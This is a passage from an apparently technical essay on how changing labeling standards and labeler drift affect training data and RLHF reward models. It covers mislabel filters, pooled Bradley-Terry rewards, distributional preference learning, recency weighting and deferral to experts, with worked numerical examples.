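A project can also try to remove wrong labels before training. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) split the training data into four parts, trained three different algorithms on three of the parts, and used the resulting models to predict the labels in the fourth. They repeated this until they had checked every part. Their majority filter discards an item if at least two of the three predictions contradict its label, while their consensus filter discards it only if all three do. The final model trains on the remaining items.

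They tested the filters on five datasets, including satellite measurements of land cover. For each dataset, they asked experts which categories people tend to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland, and swapped labels at random between those categories. On the land-cover data, a 20% swap rate in the affected categories changed 14% of all labels. As a result, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 76.5% for a model that copies the label of the most similar training example. With the majority filter, its accuracy was 85.0%. The filter removed about 82% of the swapped labels, but also about 20% of the untouched ones.

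If the algorithms treat botanical gardens as one kind of page, such a filter will discard whichever label is in the minority. It would remove the six outdated labels from the labeler who changed their mind at page 300, but the six current labels from the one who changed at page 700. The second labeler's dataset would then match the rule they had abandoned. Discarding inconsistent raters is similarly risky because it can change a dataset's verdicts without showing which are right.

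An ordinary accuracy test may not expose the problem. Brodley and Friedl warn that if the same process labeled all the data, high accuracy on the test items may only mean that the model has learned the systematic errors. When the standard changes partway through, a random test sample contains old and new labels in about the same proportions as the training data. A model that had learned the current rule perfectly would be marked wrong on every botanical garden labeled before the change. Relabeling the whole test set under the current rule avoids this.

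Concept evolution breaks several assumptions of this older work:

| Assumption | What happens when labelers stop accepting botanical gardens |
|---|---|
| Each item has one correct label | The correct label depends on which rule applies |
| Errors fall at random, at least within the affected categories | Nearly all the outdated labels are on botanical gardens |
| The error rate stays the same | Under the final rule, nearly every early label for a botanical garden is wrong, and nearly every later one is right |
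| Errors are independent | Labelers can change together, and filters trained on the same labels can learn the same outdated rule |

### Two rules in one reward model

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns the rewards of two answers, r_A and r_B, into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Training looks for rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single pair of answers, the best gap is the one that reproduces the observed share of wins:

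r_A − r_B = ln[P / (1 − P)]

Suppose A is a detailed answer and B a brief one. A wins 90% of comparisons under the old guidelines, which favor detail, and 20% under the new ones, which penalise padding. If a project collects equal numbers of comparisons under each and pools them, A wins 55%, as shown in the last row of the table.

| Comparisons used for training | A's share of wins | Learned reward gap |
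|---|---|---|
| Old guidelines only | 90% | 2.20 |
| New guidelines only | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 55% | 0.20 |

A model trained on the pooled labels learns a near-even preference between the answers, which neither rule would have produced alone. A developer who saw only the 55–45 split might conclude that the answers were about equally good, or that the raters were careless.

Training then passes this near-indifference on to the language model. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, scaled by a number τ, for moving away from the original language model. A formula in *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) implies that ideal training would multiply the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/τ). If τ = 0.5 and the language model starts out writing A and B equally often, then after training it would write A 99% of the time under the old rule,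 6% under the new one, and 60% with the pooled rewards.

As with the botanical gardens, the outcome depends on how much of the labeling happened before the change. In this example, the pooled model scores A higher when more than 43% of the comparisons were made under the old rule. At 80%, A's score is 1.15 higher, even though raters now usually reject A.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this kind of pooling in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each answer by its probability of beating another answer, averaged over all the alternatives.

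The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model that can give each answer any reward. The ranking can surprise a developer. Suppose, for example, that raters compare a long, a medium and a short answer. The old guidelines, which apply to 60% of the comparisons, rank them long, medium, short, and the new ones rank them medium, short, long. Raters always follow the guidelines they have.

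| Answer | Wins against long | Wins against medium | Wins against short | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Short | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Raters prefer the long answer to the medium one in most direct comparisons, but the medium answer gets the higher reward because raters always prefer it to the short one. If the dataset had no short answers, the long answer would get the higher reward. Whether the answer favored by one set of guidelines gets the highest reward can therefore depend on which other answers the raters compared.

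Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer's value. Slips and passing moods may come close to such noise. A revised rule doesn't, because it makes some answers more attractive and others less. In general, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

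The paper gives the date of a comparison as an example of hidden context, for raters whose preferences vary with the day or month. It also notes that raters may interpret the same instructions differently. Treating the guideline version or a labeler's current concept as hidden context is a short inference, since both can change the rater's choice and a standard reward model receives neither.

### Predicting a range of rewards

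The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution suggests that something outside the text affects how people judge the answer. For the whole dataset, the researchers calculate r², the share of the variation in reward that the answers themselves explain. Hidden context lowers it.

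They tested the method on comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Combining the two sets is close to pooling two versions of a guideline. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two together. The model had no information about which instruction applied to which comparison, so the drop is good evidence that the method can detect a mixture of two standards.

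A low r² doesn't show what caused the mixture, because it could come from raters with lasting differences in taste as easily as from a changing standard. The model also needs more than one pair of answers to estimate how wide the distributions are, because a 55% win rate fits both two similar answers with narrow distributions and two quite different ones with wide distributions. In the example with three answers, the long answer loses to the short one 40% of the time and the medium answer never loses to it, which suggests that the long answer has the wide distribution.

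A developer can be cautious by scoring each answer near the bottom of its distribution. The researchers tried this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. Scoring each answer at the 1st percentile of its distribution cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

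A cautious score suits a developer who wants an answer to be both helpful and harmless. It works less well after a guideline is revised, because it would keep penalising answers that break only the abandoned rule.

### Giving recent comparisons more weight

Son and colleagues let the rewards themselves change over time. Their method trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and multiplies the training loss for each comparison by

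γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present, t is when the rater made the comparison, and γ is between 0 and 1. The most recent comparisons get a weight of 1, and each step into the past multiplies the weight by γ.

Suppose the detailed and brief answers are compared in ten equal batches, five under each rule, and γ is 0.7. The old batches then carry about 14% of the total weight instead of 50%. A's weighted share of wins falls from 55% to 30%, and the learned gap becomes −0.84, much closer to the new rule's −1.39. But the ten batches now provide only about as much statistical information as 5.4 equally weighted ones, even for comparisons on which the old and new rules agree.

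The method assumes that the latest preferences are the ones to follow, so if a labeler got tired and labeled the last few batches badly, it would give those labels the most weight. It also assumes that preferences don't change too much in total. Son and colleagues simulated changing preferences, for example by using one existing reward model to produce the earlier labels and another to produce the later ones. Their method clearly outperformed standard training when preferences changed and matched it when they didn't. They did not test whether real labelers' standards change in a similar way.

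### Labelers whose accuracy changes

Other methods model each labeler instead of the rewards. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) models each volunteer in a project to find exploding stars with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the volunteer gives each answer for each true category. An extension of the method lets the matrix change over time.

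A labeler's confusion matrix may help distinguish carelessness from a changed concept, though this is an inference that the researchers did not test. Suppose a fifth of gardening pages are about botanical gardens, and a labeler who mislabels 5% of pages by accident stops counting those as gardening. The labeler now accepts 77% of gardening pages but still rejects 95% of other pages. A labeler who had become careless might instead label 77% of each kind correctly. However, a labeler who had become stricter about every borderline page could have the same matrix as the one who stopped accepting botanical gardens. The method also assumes that the true labels are fixed, so it treats any new rule as error.

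Models of this kind need long records of the same people. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides such records in NetEaseCrowd, a dataset of about six million labels that 2,413 workers gave over roughly six months. Workers answered questions with three options, such as which of three gestures differs most from the others. None of the 21 earlier datasets in the paper's comparison recorded when workers gave their labels.

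In some sets of tasks, a worker's accuracy differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers tried eleven existing methods for inferring the true answers, all of which assume that each worker's ability is fixed. Workers typically finished a set within a day or so, and nine of the methods were more accurate when applied to each set separately than to all six months of data at once. The best method's accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7%.

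Wang and colleagues attribute this to changes in workers' abilities over time. That is plausible, but the sets may also differ in difficulty, and a worker can do badly on a hard set without having changed. When they grouped tasks by required skill instead, the best method reached only 95.4%, so differences between broad task types don't explain most of its gain.

Nobody can tell from the dataset whether a worker is careless or has changed their idea of "differs most". It leaves out the pictures for legal reasons, so nobody can check whether a worker's new errors involve one kind of gesture. A confusion matrix wouldn't help much either if the answers are just positions, such as "the third picture".

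*Temporal-aware Language Representation Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* (Hao, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) looks for inconsistency over a much shorter period. Its method gives a label more weight if it matches the labels the same worker recently gave to similar items, on the theory that people compare each item with the few they still remember. This could catch a lapse in attention, but it would rarely catch a new rule about botanical gardens. If one page in fifty is about a botanical garden, there is a 13% chance that at least one of the previous seven pages is.

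### When to hand a case to a person

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, address a related decision. Their system labels some items itself and passes others to an expert. Ideally, it defers whenever

P_t(expert is right) ≥ P(model's best answer is right)

The subscript t means that the expert's chance of being right can vary over time, while the correct labels stay the same. A recurrent neural network estimates the expert's current accuracy. It processes items in order and receives the expert's latest known result, right or wrong. Results are available only for items that the system passed to the expert.

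In an image-labeling dataset, researchers found nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half of a session to the second. The researchers simulated experts with the accuracy patterns of three real labelers. For the one whose accuracy fell sharply late in the session, the combined system was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a system that ignored time. When they replayed that person's real answers, the gain was 3.8 points. The method also helped with simulated experts reading chest X-rays and identifying hate speech.

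Most of the improvement came from learning when the expert usually does badly. Even without feedback on the expert's answers, the first system reached 93.3%. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

The method suits a radiologist who gets tired during a shift, but it can't distinguish tiredness from a changed concept because it records only whether each answer was right. In the hate-speech experiment, Mou and colleagues justify one of their simulated patterns, a steady fall in accuracy, by citing evidence that people's judgments of abusive language shift between sessions. A moderator who had developed a better definition of hate speech would look the same as one who had stopped paying attention. The system would pass fewer cases to the moderator with the better definition and leave more to a model trained on the old labels.

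### What a dataset needs to record

A project can distinguish many of these cases if it keeps four kinds of record:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Time of each label | Shows when the answers began to shift |
| Labeler's identity | Separates a change in one person from a change of staff |
| Guideline version | Shows whether the shift followed a new instruction |
| Hidden repeats | Show whether the same person now answers the same item differently, and in which direction |

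Suppose the share of pages labeled "gardening" falls from 30% in March to 20% in April. The labels' timestamps reveal the fall, and the labeler IDs may show that stricter newcomers did most of April's work. If the same people worked in both months, the guideline versions may show that the fall began on the day of a revision. If the guidelines weren't revised, labeling some March pages again in April shows whether the labelers or the pages changed.

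Labelers should relabel some items under the same guideline version and others after a revision. The first group shows how often labelers change their answers when the instructions stay the same, and any additional change in the second is probably due to the revision. The project should also keep the items themselves so that someone can check whether the changed labels involve one kind of page.

Ten comparisons from each period will usually reveal a large shift, such as a fall in A's share of wins from 90% to 20%. A project would need about 200 comparisons from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%.

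If the developer has recorded the guideline version for each label, the reward model could also take the version as an input. The model could then learn a reward gap of 2.20 under the old guidelines and −1.39 under the new ones, and the developer would use the rewards for the new guidelines. Comparisons that the revision doesn't affect would still contribute at full weight. A change in one labeler's own standard is harder to handle this way because it has no version number. The model would need the labeler's identity and the time of each label as inputs, and most people label too few items for a reliable estimate.

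Detailed histories also create a risk for the labelers. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use records of correctness to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using them only to decide which cases to defer. The comparisons described here require only a lasting pseudonym for each person, like the anonymous worker numbers in NetEaseCrowd.
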